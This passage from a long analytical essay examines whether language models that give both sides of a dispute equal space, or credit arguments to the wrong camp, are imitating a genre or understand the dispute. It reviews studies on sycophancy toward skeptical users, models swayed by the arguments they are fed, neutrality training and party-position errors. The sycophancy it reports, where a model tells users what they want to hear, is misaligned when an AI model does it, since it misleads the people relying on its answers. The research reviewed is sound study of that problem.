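- the argument count, which is the number of distinct reasons for each side, with a repeated reason counted once;
- the hedging, which is how often each side's passage contains qualifiers such as "may" or "some claim," per 100 words;
- the verdict, which is a rating from 0 to 100 of how strongly the whole essay favors one side, from a reader who has not seen the survey.

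Let *e* be the percentage of experts who accept the more popular position on a question, among those who have a view, and let *w* be the percentage of words that the essay gives to that position. The slope of the best-fitting straight line through the points is:

slope = sum of (*e* − average *e*)(*w* − average *w*) ÷ sum of (*e* − average *e*)²

A slope of 0.5 would mean that every 10 extra points of expert agreement bring 5 extra points of space. The same calculation works for the verdict or for one side's share of the arguments. Here is an example with invented numbers for three models and four questions, all in percent except the verdict rating and the slopes:

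| Experts who agree | Model A, words | Model B, words | Model C, words | Model C, verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 50 |
| 60 | 51 | 59 | 49 | 62 |
| 80 | 49 | 78 | 50 | 79 |
| 90 | 52 | 87 | 50 | 91 |
| Slope | 0.02 | 0.89 | −0.01 | 0.99 |

For Model A, expert agreement averages 70 and the word share averages 50.5. Multiplying each pair of differences from those averages gives 10, −5, −15 and 30, which add up to 20. The squared differences in expert agreement add up to 1,000, so the slope is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 0.02.

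A slope near 0, like Model A's, means that the model divides space equally regardless of expert agreement. A slope near 1, like Model B's, means that space is roughly proportional to expert agreement. Model C looks the same as Model A on word share, but its verdicts follow the experts closely, as in the chapter on continental drift. Counting words alone would not have shown this difference.

Four questions are too few for a real study. A researcher would want dozens, with several essays on each, and the slope would mean little unless expert agreement varied across the questions. A coarse rating scale can also hide differences. Cheon first had an automated judge rate answers from 0 to 3, and the ratings showed almost no change, although counts of particular kinds of phrase in the same answers changed clearly. Comparing two essays side by side may also reveal differences that rating each one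 alone would miss.

### Why proportional space can be the wrong standard

Suppose 97 percent of experts agree and the essay has 300 words for the two sides. Dividing the space in proportion would give the minority nine words, barely enough to name its position and not enough to explain why anyone holds it.

Correcting a mistake can also take longer than stating the truth. A writer can say in one short sentence that human activity is the main cause of recent warming. To explain why changes in the sun do not account for it, the writer has to describe the solar theory, say what it would predict, and compare that with the measurements. An essay could spend half its words on the solar theory and still refute it well, so the word share should count only passages that defend a side, not every passage that mentions it.

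Expert agreement is also an imperfect measure of how strong the evidence is. Sixty percent of experts may agree because good evidence is still spreading through the field, or because the evidence is thin and people are guessing. Many questions, such as rent control, also mix facts and values. Stray and colleagues argue that most questions people really fight over are mixed in this way, and they suspect that most disputes about facts are about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. Their view seems right for most policy questions but less convincing for evolution.

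Some people would divide space by how many members of the public hold each view. Stray and colleagues discuss a rule of this kind for choosing which positions to include. If an answer has room for *k* positions and the population has *n* people, any like-minded group of at least *n* ÷ *k* people should be represented. With room for four positions and a population of 1,000, a group of 250 would qualify. The rule includes a view if enough people hold it, however weak the arguments for it are. In a country where a quarter of the population rejects evolution, an answer with room for four positions would have to include that view, even though a survey of biologists would not justify including it.

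A slope of 1 is therefore a reference point, not the ideal. A writer may have good reasons to keep the word share flat, but it is much harder to justify keeping the arguments, the hedging and the verdict flat too.

### Changing the arguments a model reads

No study has yet produced a table like the one above for balanced essays, but several have tested parts of the idea. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, tested whether models change position when the arguments in front of them change. They took 107 disputed questions from ProCon, a website of the Encyclopaedia Britannica that collects arguments for and against, and put the questions into neutral wording. Before answering, a model read one of four sets of arguments:

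- none at all;
- arguments for one side only;
- three arguments for one side and one for the other;
- equal numbers for both sides.

The model then had to pick a side. Each question came in six wordings, with 15 trials of each. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4 and two sizes of Llama 3.1 answered all 107 questions. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini answered only the ten on which the other five disagreed most.

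In general, the models moved toward the side with more arguments, and they moved further when the mix was more lopsided. When given no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. Given only arguments for removal, it favored removal every time, and given only arguments against, it opposed removal 97.2 percent of the time. When the arguments were three to one for removal, it favored removal in 93.3 percent of trials, but when they were three to one against, it opposed removal in only 59.4 percent.

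Some of the changes were less orderly. The larger Llama model's answers opposed the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, in every trial in which it was given only arguments against the law. Adding one argument in favor cut that share to 6.7 percent, even though most of the arguments were still against the law. The smaller Llama model's support for banning TikTok rose by 12.2 percentage points when it was given only arguments against a ban. On 21 questions, however, all five models gave nearly the same answer almost every time when they were given no arguments.

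Triedman and Shmatikov combine the results into a score for "open-mindedness," which is easy to mistake for evidence sensitivity. For each question:

score = (100 ÷ 9) × sum of (weight × change in the share of answers for one side)

The sum includes only the sets of arguments that reverse the model's usual answer. A reversal has a weight of 3 after equal numbers of arguments, 2 after a three-to-one mix, and 1 after one-sided arguments. For example, if the share of answers in favor falls from 0.67 to 0.14 after a three-to-one mix, the change of 0.53 adds 1.06 to the sum. Reversals after balanced arguments get the most weight, though such arguments are usually the weakest reason to change an answer. This makes sense for a measure of how easily outside material can sway a model. But a writer who tracked the evidence well could score low, and Triedman and Shmatikov say that a higher score is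 not necessarily better.

The study has two other limits here. The models chose a side instead of writing essays, so the results do not show how they would divide the space. Also, having more arguments is not the same as having stronger ones, and a model could follow the majority by repeating whatever it had read most of, as genre imitation would also predict. A better test would set three versions of the same poor argument against one large, careful study and see which side the model favored.

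Newer models also follow what they read. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied systems that search a collection of documents and pass the results to a model before it answers. As the collection leaned further toward one side, so did Claude Opus 4.8's answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-4-Maverick also leaned the same way as the documents. But the prompt told the models to answer using only those documents, so they were partly following instructions.

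These results count against the idea that models give the same even-handed answer whatever the material. They are weaker evidence of whether a model weighs the material well.

### Skeptical users and settled science

Cheon studied the reverse situation, in which the evidence stayed the same and the user's attitude changed. Language models are known to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic model might give a doubter a falsely balanced answer.

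The study tested three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some questions called for a plain statement of fact, while others contained a common myth that the user presented as their own view. The user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly skeptical or strongly skeptical. The models produced 135,000 responses in all.

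The judge's scores for false balance stayed near the bottom of the scale at every level of user skepticism. In Llama's answers about climate change, the rate of language asserting the scientific consensus rose from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly skeptical one. Qwen's rate rose less, by 0.054, and Mistral's hardly changed. Remarks that expressed concern instead of doubt had almost no effect on any of the models, so they were not simply reacting to any attitude a user expressed. An independent judge who compared pairs of Llama's answers picked the one written for the skeptic as firmer 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

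This is good evidence that these models do not treat every question as evenly balanced, but weaker evidence that they weigh the science. Encyclopedias and textbooks do not usually give evolution and its rejection equal space, so a model that imitated published writing on each topic would also assert the consensus. Genre imitation can therefore produce a positive slope on famous questions, because the conventions of the genre differ from one topic to another.

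The results also varied in ways that are hard to explain if each model relied on a stable estimate of the evidence. Skepticism strengthened Llama's rebuttals of climate myths but slightly weakened its rebuttals of vaccine myths. In a five-turn conversation about climate, as the user became more skeptical, Llama's statements of fact grew weaker and its rebuttals of myths grew stronger, though this part of the study used few questions.

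Even a steady answer can have more than one explanation. A writer who cared only about the evidence might give a skeptic the same answer as anyone else, and in single exchanges Mistral did this. Cheon then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from each model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly skeptical. The probes were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but at most 72 percent of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral did not resist the skepticism so much as fail to register it. The probes cannot prove this on their own, since a model may hold information in a form that a simple classifier does not pick up. (A more flexible classifier did no better on Mistral.)

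All three models are small and old by the standards of October 2026, and Cheon leaves open whether larger models behave the same way. Yang and colleagues tested newer models, but on contested policy questions, so their results do not settle the question.

### Instructions and rewards for balance

The main rival to genre imitation as an explanation of equal space is that the prompt asked for it or that training rewarded it.

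Stray and colleagues provide the best evidence of how strong that reward could be. They asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI answers on 20 value-laden issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. Each person gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each. Almost all of the 200 prompts came from Reddit posts, and each prompt had eight answers. Five were ordinary answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and one balanced answer. The balanced answer gave each side a short paragraph, between an opening and a closing that took no position.

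They define a neutral answer by how people on the two sides react to it. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the average approval of each side, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer gains more approval from one side without losing approval from the other. Then:

maximum equal approval = the answer on the frontier with the smallest difference between *s*₁ and *s*₂

The balanced format won by this standard on 60 percent of the issues, and the runner-up won on 15 percent. Across all issues, its average approval was 0.68 among people on the more conservative side and 0.69 among people on the more liberal side, compared with 0.60 and 0.72 for GPT-5.4's ordinary answers. People rated answers arguing for their own side only slightly higher, at about 0.75, and answers arguing for the opposing side below 0.50. Balanced answers did worse on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval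 was 26 percent lower for answers that presented both sides than for answers that argued only their own, apparently because they objected to the other side appearing at all.

This symmetry came from the researchers, whose prompt required the two paragraphs to be the "SAME length" and who generated a new answer whenever the two sides took up different numbers of lines. Measured by word share, these answers would have a slope of about 0 on any set of questions, so the slope would reflect the prompt, not what GPT-5.4 knows.

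Readers seldom complained about false balance. They strongly disliked 4 percent of the balanced answers, compared with 7 percent of the ordinary answers and 14 percent of the one-sided ones. Of the comments on disliked balanced answers, 10 percent objected to false balance, compared with 6 percent for ordinary answers and 7 percent for one-sided ones. So about one in 250 ratings of balanced answers combined strong dislike with a complaint about false balance. One of these critics wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." But Stray and colleagues chose issues on which people disagree about values, and giving equal space to the rejection of evolution would probably have drawn more complaints.

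When people liked a balanced answer, 66 percent of their comments praised its balance and only 3 percent praised its evidence. For ordinary answers that people liked, the figures were 29 and 10 percent. The 150-word limit left little room for evidence, which may explain some of this. Still, a developer who trained a model on this approval would reward an even division much more often than a well-supported one. Stray and colleagues expect that approval from both sides would also push models toward accuracy, because people would object to misleading arguments from their opponents, but they leave testing this to future work.

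Developers have reasons to pursue balance. Stray and colleagues note that in July 2025 the White House required government contractors to use "ideologically neutral" AI, and that companies have tuned their models against various tests of neutrality. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all published material on even-handedness or political bias in their models. According to Stray and colleagues, the companies' tests consider only the divide between American liberals and conservatives, and give few details of their methods. Such tests can measure whether a model treats liberals and conservatives alike, but not whether it treats well-supported claims differently from poorly supported ones.

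The refusals in the study by Triedman and Shmatikov look like the result of such training. When Claude Opus 4 had read no arguments about gun control, it declined to pick a side in 83.3 percent of trials. When it had read any arguments, even an equal number for each side, it almost never declined. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that its developer trained it not to state political views. Whatever the cause, a small change in the prompt was enough to make the model pick a side.

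Companies that build products on these models can add their own instructions. Yang and colleagues tested a prompt that tells the model to "Weigh the strongest evidence on each side even-handedly" and, if the question is truly contested, to reflect that in the answer. A writer could follow this prompt and still conclude that one side is right. On a scale from −1 to +1, the prompt alone moved Claude Opus 4.8's average position 0.02 to 0.13 closer to neutral. Changing the documents the model read, so that it usually received two for each side and one neutral one, moved the average by 0.19 to 0.29.

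That quota suited the contested policy questions in the study. If a company used it for every topic, the model would receive two documents against evolution whenever the search could find them. The essay might then look balanced because the software had balanced the sources, and a reader who saw only the essay could not tell that this was the reason.

### Reporters who know the evidence

People also give equal space to unequal evidence for reasons other than ignorance. A reporter who has covered climate change for ten years may know that nearly all climate scientists think people are causing the warming. But if her newspaper expects a quotation from each side, she may still give both sides the same number of paragraphs. Media researchers have studied this habit for decades. Cheon cites *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff's 2004 study of how leading American newspapers covered global warming.

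Equal space also protects the reporter. Stray and colleagues describe the hostile media effect, which psychologists have repeatedly found: people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against their own side. She will therefore get complaints whatever she writes. She can answer them easily by pointing out that each side got five paragraphs, which anyone can check. If she gave one side eight and the other two, she would have to defend her own judgment of the science.

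Many writers who understand a dispute may therefore give both sides equal space, which would keep the pattern's likelihood ratio close to 1. A model whose training rewarded balance is in much the same position as the reporter, so its equal paragraphs are just as weak as evidence of ignorance.

The reporter would reveal her knowledge if someone asked her which side was right and why. A direct question can also distinguish a model's competence from its performance, preferably in a separate conversation so that the essay doesn't influence the answer. If the answer is that specialists are evenly split when they are not, the error is factual and more serious than giving both sides equal space.

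### When equal space counts as evidence

Equal space is almost no evidence of imitation when the dispute is about values or the user asked for both sides, because imitation and understanding both predict it in those cases. It is some evidence when the question is factual, specialists largely agree, nobody asked for balance, and the essay also hedges both sides equally and favors neither in its verdict. Even then, training could still be the cause.

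An invented dispute gives a cleaner test. Suppose the two villages with the footbridge disagree about whether its old piers will hold. In one version of the prompt, six of the twelve engineers who inspected the piers think they will, and in another, eleven do. Everything else stays the same, and the prompt asks for an essay on the dispute without mentioning balance. A writer who understands the dispute should treat the two cases differently, at least in the verdict if not in the space given to each side. A model that wrote the same essay both times would be ignoring the change in how many engineers think the piers will hold.

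A model could still pass by reacting to the number eleven, so a third version should add that all eleven engineers relied on the same faulty survey, while the twelfth took new measurements. The majority then has the weaker evidence. If the essay becomes less confident in the majority, this is fairly good evidence that the model is using the engineers' reasons and not just their number. A model that had only learned to give more space to the larger group would probably leave its essay unchanged, or mention the survey but keep the same verdict.

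Passing this test would show only part of what modeled disagreement requires. A writer can know that nearly all biologists accept evolution without knowing why the few who reject it do so, or which of their arguments an ordinary religious believer would also reject. To describe those people correctly, the writer has to know who makes which argument and why.

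## Arguments credited to the wrong side

Suppose an essay on rent control reports that the city's tenants' union opposes the cap because it would discourage construction. The union is real and so is the argument, but builders make that argument, while the union campaigns for the cap. Misattribution means crediting a real argument or position to a person or camp that does not hold it. (Making up a union would be a separate fault, fabrication.)

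Crediting an argument to the wrong side looks like better evidence of imitation than using a fixed outline or giving both sides equal space. The model seems to have failed to track who argues what, and it can imitate the genre without doing so, as long as the critics' paragraph contains the sort of thing critics usually say.

### Four kinds of misattribution

In a reversed-polarity error, an essay assigns a group to the wrong side of a question or presents a reason for a policy as a reason against it. An example is an essay that says a tenants' union opposes a rent cap.

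An essay can misstate a group's position by relying on a stereotype. Suppose a landlords' association has accepted a rent cap in return for lower property taxes. An essay that says the association rejects any limit on rents has given the position people expect of landlords instead of the one this association took.

A quotation error is crediting a view to someone who mentioned it only to reject it. Suppose a councillor tells a meeting, "Some people say that anyone who can't afford this city should leave. I find that shameful." An essay makes this error if it lists her among those who want poorer residents to leave.

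In an association error, the model credits an argument to whichever side people connect with its subject. An environmental group that campaigns against nuclear power often talks about emissions, so the model credits it with the pro-nuclear argument that reactors keep emissions low.

One mistake can fit two of these descriptions. When the environmental group ends up on the wrong side, a reader who sees only the essay may not be able to tell whether the writer followed an association or misread a quotation.

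### Arguments that rival camps share

Opposing sides sometimes make the same argument. Builders claim that a cap reduces construction, and some supporters of the cap agree but want it anyway. An essay that credits the claim to supporters could therefore be right. In the doping debate that Kim and colleagues describe, both sides argue from unequal access to drugs. In such cases the sides draw different conclusions from the claim and give it different weight.

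To check whether an argument is credited to the right side, a reader needs a record of who has argued what, such as a manifesto, a vote, a speech or a survey of members. Plausibility is not enough, because a writer who knew nothing about the camp would also choose something plausible, and real camps sometimes hold surprising views. The record should include the camp's conclusion and the date, because camps change their minds. It should also make clear whose view it is, since party leaders may support a policy that most of their voters dislike.

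Much of the available evidence is about political parties because they have offices and manifestos, unlike loose camps such as "critics of rent control."

### Tests of stated party positions

Before German elections, many voters use the Wahl-O-Mat, a website of the Federal Agency for Civic Education. The parties themselves answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" to each of a set of political statements, and voters compare these answers with their own. The set for the federal election of February 2025 had 38 statements.

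*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) compared five parties' official answers to a set of statements with the answers given by two AI tools for voters, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE. Both tools search party programs and pass the results to a language model. The researchers asked about each statement in two wordings, one that offered "neutral" as an option and one that asked only whether the party agreed. Wahl.Chat's answers differed from the official ones in 25 percent of cases, and WAHLWEISE's in 54 percent.

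The tools put parties on the wrong side less often than these figures suggest. Wahl.Chat gave the opposite of the official answer in only 5.53 percent of cases, and in the remaining deviations either the tool or the party was neutral. For WAHLWEISE, the researchers counted refusals and answers like "no clear position" as neutral, so in some of the 54 percent, the tool attributed no position to the party.

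The individual mistakes are more informative than the totals. The FDP, a liberal, pro-business party, agreed that the law should continue to allow new heating systems that run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat answered that the party might be opposed because it supports climate-friendly heating and carbon trading. This answer mixes up allowing something with favoring it. Someone who understood the party's preference for market solutions would have expected it to oppose a ban.

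WAHLWEISE made a cruder association when the researchers asked which party was most likely to represent the values of the "Free National Socialists," a neo-Nazi group whose name they misspelled. It chose the FDP, partly on the grounds that a liberal outlook goes with "free thinking and individualism." The wording did encourage WAHLWEISE to name a party, and with slightly different capitalization and a different chat history, the tool answered that no party fit.

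These tests date from February 2025, and Dormuth and colleagues could not reproduce all the results even a few days later. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested what models know about German parties on a larger scale, with 39 models and 4,788 positions of 64 parties. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini tied for the best accuracy at 67.1 percent, ahead of the larger GPT-4o at 62.4 percent. Many of the models are older, so the result does not show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Most of the parties are also small, and many well-informed Germans would do badly on them.

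Newer models do well when they are given the relevant text. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash on party positions from the 2025 German and Dutch elections. The models received a passage explaining a party's position and answered a user's question about it. Three other models judged whether each answer was faithful to the passage, neutral in tone and suitably confident. For the German parties, the combined score averaged 97 percent when the passage was clear, 86 percent when the researchers removed it, 85 percent when they made it vague and 80 percent when they added a passage that contradicted it. The score also covers tone and confidence, so 80 percent does not mean that the models misattributed one position in five.

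Without the passage, GPT-5.4 declined to state a position every time. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that the evidence was missing, but often answered from memory anyway. Those answers matched the party's real position 93 percent of the time for Claude and 79 percent for Qwen. These figures look much better than the ones in *MÖVE*, but they cover only the larger parties and only the questions the models answered.

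In another condition, the researchers replaced the party's position with that of the party farthest from it ideologically. A model that relied on stereotypes should have ignored the change and, for example, given a left-wing party its usual left-wing view. Scores stayed within one percentage point of those in the ordinary condition, although the models softened the party's language more often. So these models can report a surprising position when a text states it outright.

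The models handled contradictory passages less well. With German parties, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted whichever position came first and did not mention the other. For two newer parties, the BSW in Germany and the BBB in the Netherlands, the models tended to merge the two positions into one that neither passage stated. Peters and colleagues suspect that the models' prior beliefs about each party affect how they handle conflicts, but they inferred those beliefs from the answers rather than measuring them. The preference for the first passage did not appear with the Dutch parties.

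### Speakers who quote their opponents

Politicians often repeat an opponent's view before attacking it, so parliamentary debates are a good place to look for quotation errors. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2026) had language models label passages as showing solidarity with migrants, anti-solidarity, both or neither. They noticed that the models sometimes labeled speakers as hostile to migrants when the speakers were criticizing that hostility.

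To find out how common this was, the researchers examined passages since 1990 that at least one of three models had labeled anti-solidarity but human readers had not. From 2015 on, quotation errors made up 7.9 percent of the models' 479 anti-solidarity labels, and all clear false alarms together made up 11.3 percent. That is about 38 quotation errors among 54 false alarms, so when a model wrongly found hostility to migrants, it was usually because the speaker had been describing someone else's view.

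The audit uses a narrower definition of misattribution than the one here. It counts only hostile views credited to their critics, and leaves out friendly views credited to people who mocked them. The 7.9 percent is also a share of all anti-solidarity labels, whether or not the speaker quoted anybody, so it doesn't measure how often a model makes this mistake when a speaker does quote an opponent.

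Two of the models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.3-70B, made this mistake most with speakers from the Greens and the Left. Stereotypes about the parties cannot explain this, because the researchers had removed the speakers' names and parties from the text given to the models. A likelier reason is that members of these parties quote hostile views more often in order to condemn them. Errors that cluster around one camp are therefore not necessarily evidence that a model stereotypes it.

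### Reversed arguments and softened criticism

A simpler test of polarity is to give a model one argument and ask which side it supports. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues did this with two large collections in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (2026). The UKP corpus has sentences on eight topics, including abortion, nuclear energy and the minimum wage, each labeled by people as for, against or not an argument. The Args.me corpus has arguments from debate websites, labeled only as for or against. GPT-5.2, the best single model in most of the tests, correctly labeled 78.0 percent of the UKP sentences and 91.9 percent of the Args.me arguments.

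On UKP, the models' most frequent mistake was to treat a neutral sentence as an argument, so most of their errors there were probably not reversals. On Args.me, the only choices are for and against, so every wrong label is a reversal. GPT-5.2 gave a wrong label about 8 percent of the time. Some of these errors may come from faults in the collection, which includes off-topic entries and text that is not an argument. Accuracy typically varied by two to four percentage points from one topic or debate website to another, so the models' skill was not limited to a few subjects. But they had persistent trouble with implicit criticism, where the writer attacks a position without saying so.

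Scientists also record agreement and disagreement when they cite each other. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed sentences that cited earlier work from 1,746 papers on language technology. They gave six models the sentence on either side of each gap, the section heading and a few facts about the paper, and asked them to choose real papers to cite and write a new sentence. Another model then classified each original and replacement as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or just mentioning it.

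The models replaced 12.5 to 31.1 percent of contrasting sentences with supporting ones, depending on the model, but only 3.6 to 7.6 percent of supporting sentences with contrasting ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models turn criticism into endorsement far more often than the reverse.

Here the models never saw the original sentence and chose the papers themselves, so they did not misattribute an author's view by reporting criticism as praise. A person filling the same gap from two neighboring sentences might also miss that a criticism belonged there.

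The lopsided rates come largely from a general tendency to write supporting sentences. GPT-5.1 wrote supporting sentences 41 percent of the time overall and contrasting ones 14 percent of the time. If the surrounding text had had no effect on its output, about 41 percent of the contrasting originals would have become supporting and about 14 percent of the supporting ones would have become contrasting. GPT-5.1 turned only 29 percent of the contrasting sentences into supporting ones, and no model exceeded 7.6 percent in the other direction, so the context had some effect. A model with this tendency could make the camps in a balanced essay seem to agree more than they do, even if it had learned their positions correctly.

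### Stereotyped partisans

Reporting what a camp believes is easier than working out how its members would respond to something new. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) studied the harder task with data from America in One Room, a 2019 event with 526 American voters. They answered a survey, received balanced briefing materials on five policy areas and discussed them, then answered the same survey again. Wali and Tayyab created a persona for each participant from 13 facts, such as party, age and income. A model answered the survey as each persona, once without the briefing and once after reading it.

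Five of the questions were about whether "those people," meaning supporters of the other party, were honest, informed and thinking clearly. The table gives the average change in hostility on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Who answered | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

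The people became slightly less hostile, while GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, whether they were Democrats, Republicans or independents. Three other models' personas also became less hostile, but the change was five to seven times as large as in the people. DeepSeek V3's personas hardly changed.

Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects like gardening and the history of pasta. Hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. So the political content made GPT-5.1's personas angrier, raising their hostility by 1.25 points compared with the irrelevant articles. The result also shows that the measurement is unstable, because reading unrelated articles should not improve anyone's opinion of the other party.

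When the questions named the parties, GPT-5.1's personas became 0.24 points more hostile to the opposing party and 1.09 points less hostile to their own. Gemini's personas became 0.34 points less hostile to the opposing party, while their score for their own party rose by 0.42. Wali and Tayyab take this as a sign that the models stereotype partisans differently, GPT-5.1 as hostile to opponents and Gemini as loyal to their own side. "Loyal" is a puzzling label for Gemini's personas because most of the statements were negative, so a higher score would seem to mean a harsher view of their own party.

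Wali and Tayyab conclude that, in general, stereotypes overrode the briefing. The evidence supports this for GPT-5.1 but leaves some room for doubt. The human participants had moderated discussions and heard from competing experts, while the models only read the briefing, so nobody knows whether reading alone would have made people less hostile. When Wali and Tayyab simulated a discussion by showing the personas one another's answers, GPT-5.1's increase shrank from 0.50 to 0.17. The evidence also comes from only five questions.

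This is compatible with the finding in *Polistemics* that models will report a position that doesn't fit the party, because the tasks were different. Peters and colleagues gave the models the position itself, while Wali and Tayyab gave them arguments and asked them to work out what a certain kind of person would think of those arguments. A stereotype has more influence when the text does not supply the answer. This is the case for most balanced essays, since users seldom attach a record of what each side has said.

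### A false model is still a model

Misattribution can be used to argue that the model is imitating. A writer who represents who holds which position will credit arguments to the people who make them. The model credits them to other people, so by this reasoning it does not represent who holds which position and must be filling in a familiar form.

This assumes that anyone who models a dispute models it correctly, but people often have a detailed picture of the other side that is wrong. Someone who believes that all landlords want to abolish every rent rule has a theory of landlords and can apply it to new cases. When the city exempts new buildings from the cap, this person will predict that landlords who own only old buildings will object as loudly as before, and that landlords planning to build will object too. The second prediction may be wrong, but it comes from a picture of landlords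 and their reasons, which a pure imitator would not have. Likewise, the student with the wrong syllable count for a haiku has a mistaken concept of haiku rather than none.

A consistent stereotype is therefore evidence that the model is inaccurate, but only weak evidence that it is imitating the genre. GPT-5.1's answers could come from a crude theory that political material makes partisans angrier at their opponents. Wali and Tayyab describe the behavior as retrieving a stereotype instead of reasoning, but acknowledge that behavior alone cannot identify the process behind it.

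Asking the same questions twice helps to show whether a language model has learned some parties' positions wrongly or is guessing, which the error rate alone can't show. Suppose a model puts parties on the wrong side of 20 statements out of 100, and a researcher asks about all 100 again in different words. If the model has learned 60 of the positions correctly and guesses the other 40, it will again get about 20 wrong, but it will change its answer on about 20 statements, half of the ones it guessed. If it has instead learned 20 positions wrongly, it will give the same answers as before, including the same 20 mistakes.

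Random errors, like the guesses in this example, suggest that the model has not learned what the camps in question believe. Such errors are good evidence of imitation if the camps are famous and the essay describes them fluently. They are much weaker evidence if the camps are obscure, because a person who understood the main dispute might also have to guess about a party with a few hundred members.

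Directional errors lean the same way each time. They may come from a false theory of one camp or from a habit that affects every camp, such as the preference for supporting citations. A researcher can tell these apart by checking whether the errors follow from a single false belief about a camp. A model that wrongly thinks a party opposes all public spending should also misstate the party's view on a new railway, while a model that habitually sounds agreeable should soften everyone's criticism, whatever the subject. Pietroń and colleagues found that combining GPT-5.2's answers to four wordings of the question raised its accuracy on Args.me only from 91.9 to 92.4 percent, so most of its reversals there did not depend on the wording. Such errors could be consistent misreadings by the model or mistakes in the human labels.

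Self-contradicting errors are the strongest evidence for imitation. If one paragraph of an essay has the tenants' union opposing the cap and another has it campaigning for the cap, no single belief about the union, true or false, explains both. Dormuth and colleagues found contradictions between separate answers. When asked whether the far-right AfD supported, opposed or was neutral on letting the police use facial recognition at train stations, Wahl.Chat answered that the party rejected it. When asked only whether the party agreed or not, the tool answered that the party's demand for modern surveillance technology could include facial recognition.

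WAHLWEISE did this on a larger scale. On 99 of 190 combinations of party and statement, the tool changed from agreement or neutrality under the first wording to disagreement under the second. It never changed the other way. Much of this happened because the second wording offered no neutral option, but 15 of the 99 had started as agreement. Those 15 answers depended more on the form of the question than on the party's views.

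A model can attribute contradictory positions to a camp without making an error. The camp may be divided, or may have changed its mind over time. A search tool may also have found one passage about limiting surveillance and another about equipping the police, and the same manifesto can contain both. Error is a more likely explanation when the contradiction is within one essay and concerns one group at one time.

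### How well people describe their opponents

People who follow politics closely also get their opponents wrong. Political scientists have repeatedly found that supporters of each American party think the other party's supporters are more extreme than they really are. These partisans have a vivid but exaggerated picture of the dispute. If well-informed people rely on stereotypes nearly as often as language models do, a stereotype in an essay is only weak evidence of whether its writer understands the dispute or is imitating others.

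In some ways, the personas in Wali and Tayyab's study were less hostile to their opponents than real voters were. Before any briefing, human participants' agreement with one negative statement about the other side averaged 7.67 out of 10, compared with 4.47 for GPT-5.1's personas. On that question, the model's increase of about half a point would still leave its personas far less hostile than the people they imitated.

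Careful readers also disagree about what position a speaker holds. Kostikova and colleagues trained student assistants to label the parliamentary debates, then compared each assistant with the consensus of the others. On a score where 1 is perfect, the assistants averaged 0.78 for one set of passages and 0.58 for a set of older ones. GPT-5, given a few examples, scored 0.71 and 0.58. When a passage contained both friendly and hostile elements, the assistants recognized the mixture 42 percent of the time and GPT-5 did so 27 percent of the time. A reader who mistakes a mixed view for a one-sided one will later credit the speaker with more than the speaker claimed.

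Other errors have no obvious human counterpart. A German voter might easily misremember the FDP's policy on heating, but would be very unlikely to link the party to neo-Nazis because both are associated with the word "free." An association error like that has a higher likelihood ratio than a stereotype does. However, this example came from an older tool, in response to a question that invited a bad answer.

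The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test as a way to measure how well someone understands the other side. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. Caplan's version has a person try to pass as a member of a camp they disagree with. A socialist might answer questions about taxes as a libertarian would, while real libertarians answer the same questions, and judges try to pick out the impostor. The real libertarians are needed for comparison because judges sometimes reject them too. If judges accept 70 percent of the real libertarians and 65 percent of the socialists, the socialists have done very well, even though the judges rejected more than a third of them.

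A stereotype will often fail this test, since members of a camp tend to notice when someone gives them a motive they don't have. Stray and colleagues' survey of AI answers came close to running the test on a language model, and found that people generally approved of the answers GPT-5.4 wrote for their own side. But the survey asked whether people approved of an answer, and a libertarian may approve of an essay even if no libertarian would have written it.

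Passing the test is also weaker evidence of understanding for a language model than for a person. A socialist has probably read little libertarian writing and has to work out what a libertarian would say. A language model has read a great deal of it, so it could pass by imitating how libertarians usually write. Wali and Tayyab found that all five models' answers varied much less than people's. Judges might therefore mistake one simulated libertarian for a real one, but they would detect a hundred of them because their answers would agree too often.

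The test also examines one camp at a time, while a balanced essay has to keep the arguments of several camps separate. A version for essays could show the finished text to members of every camp it describes and ask them to mark which arguments they would make and which belong to someone else. The tenants' union would immediately spot the mistake about construction. Rival camps might both claim an argument they share, and the researcher would then need to ask what each concludes from it.

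## Invented proponents and sources

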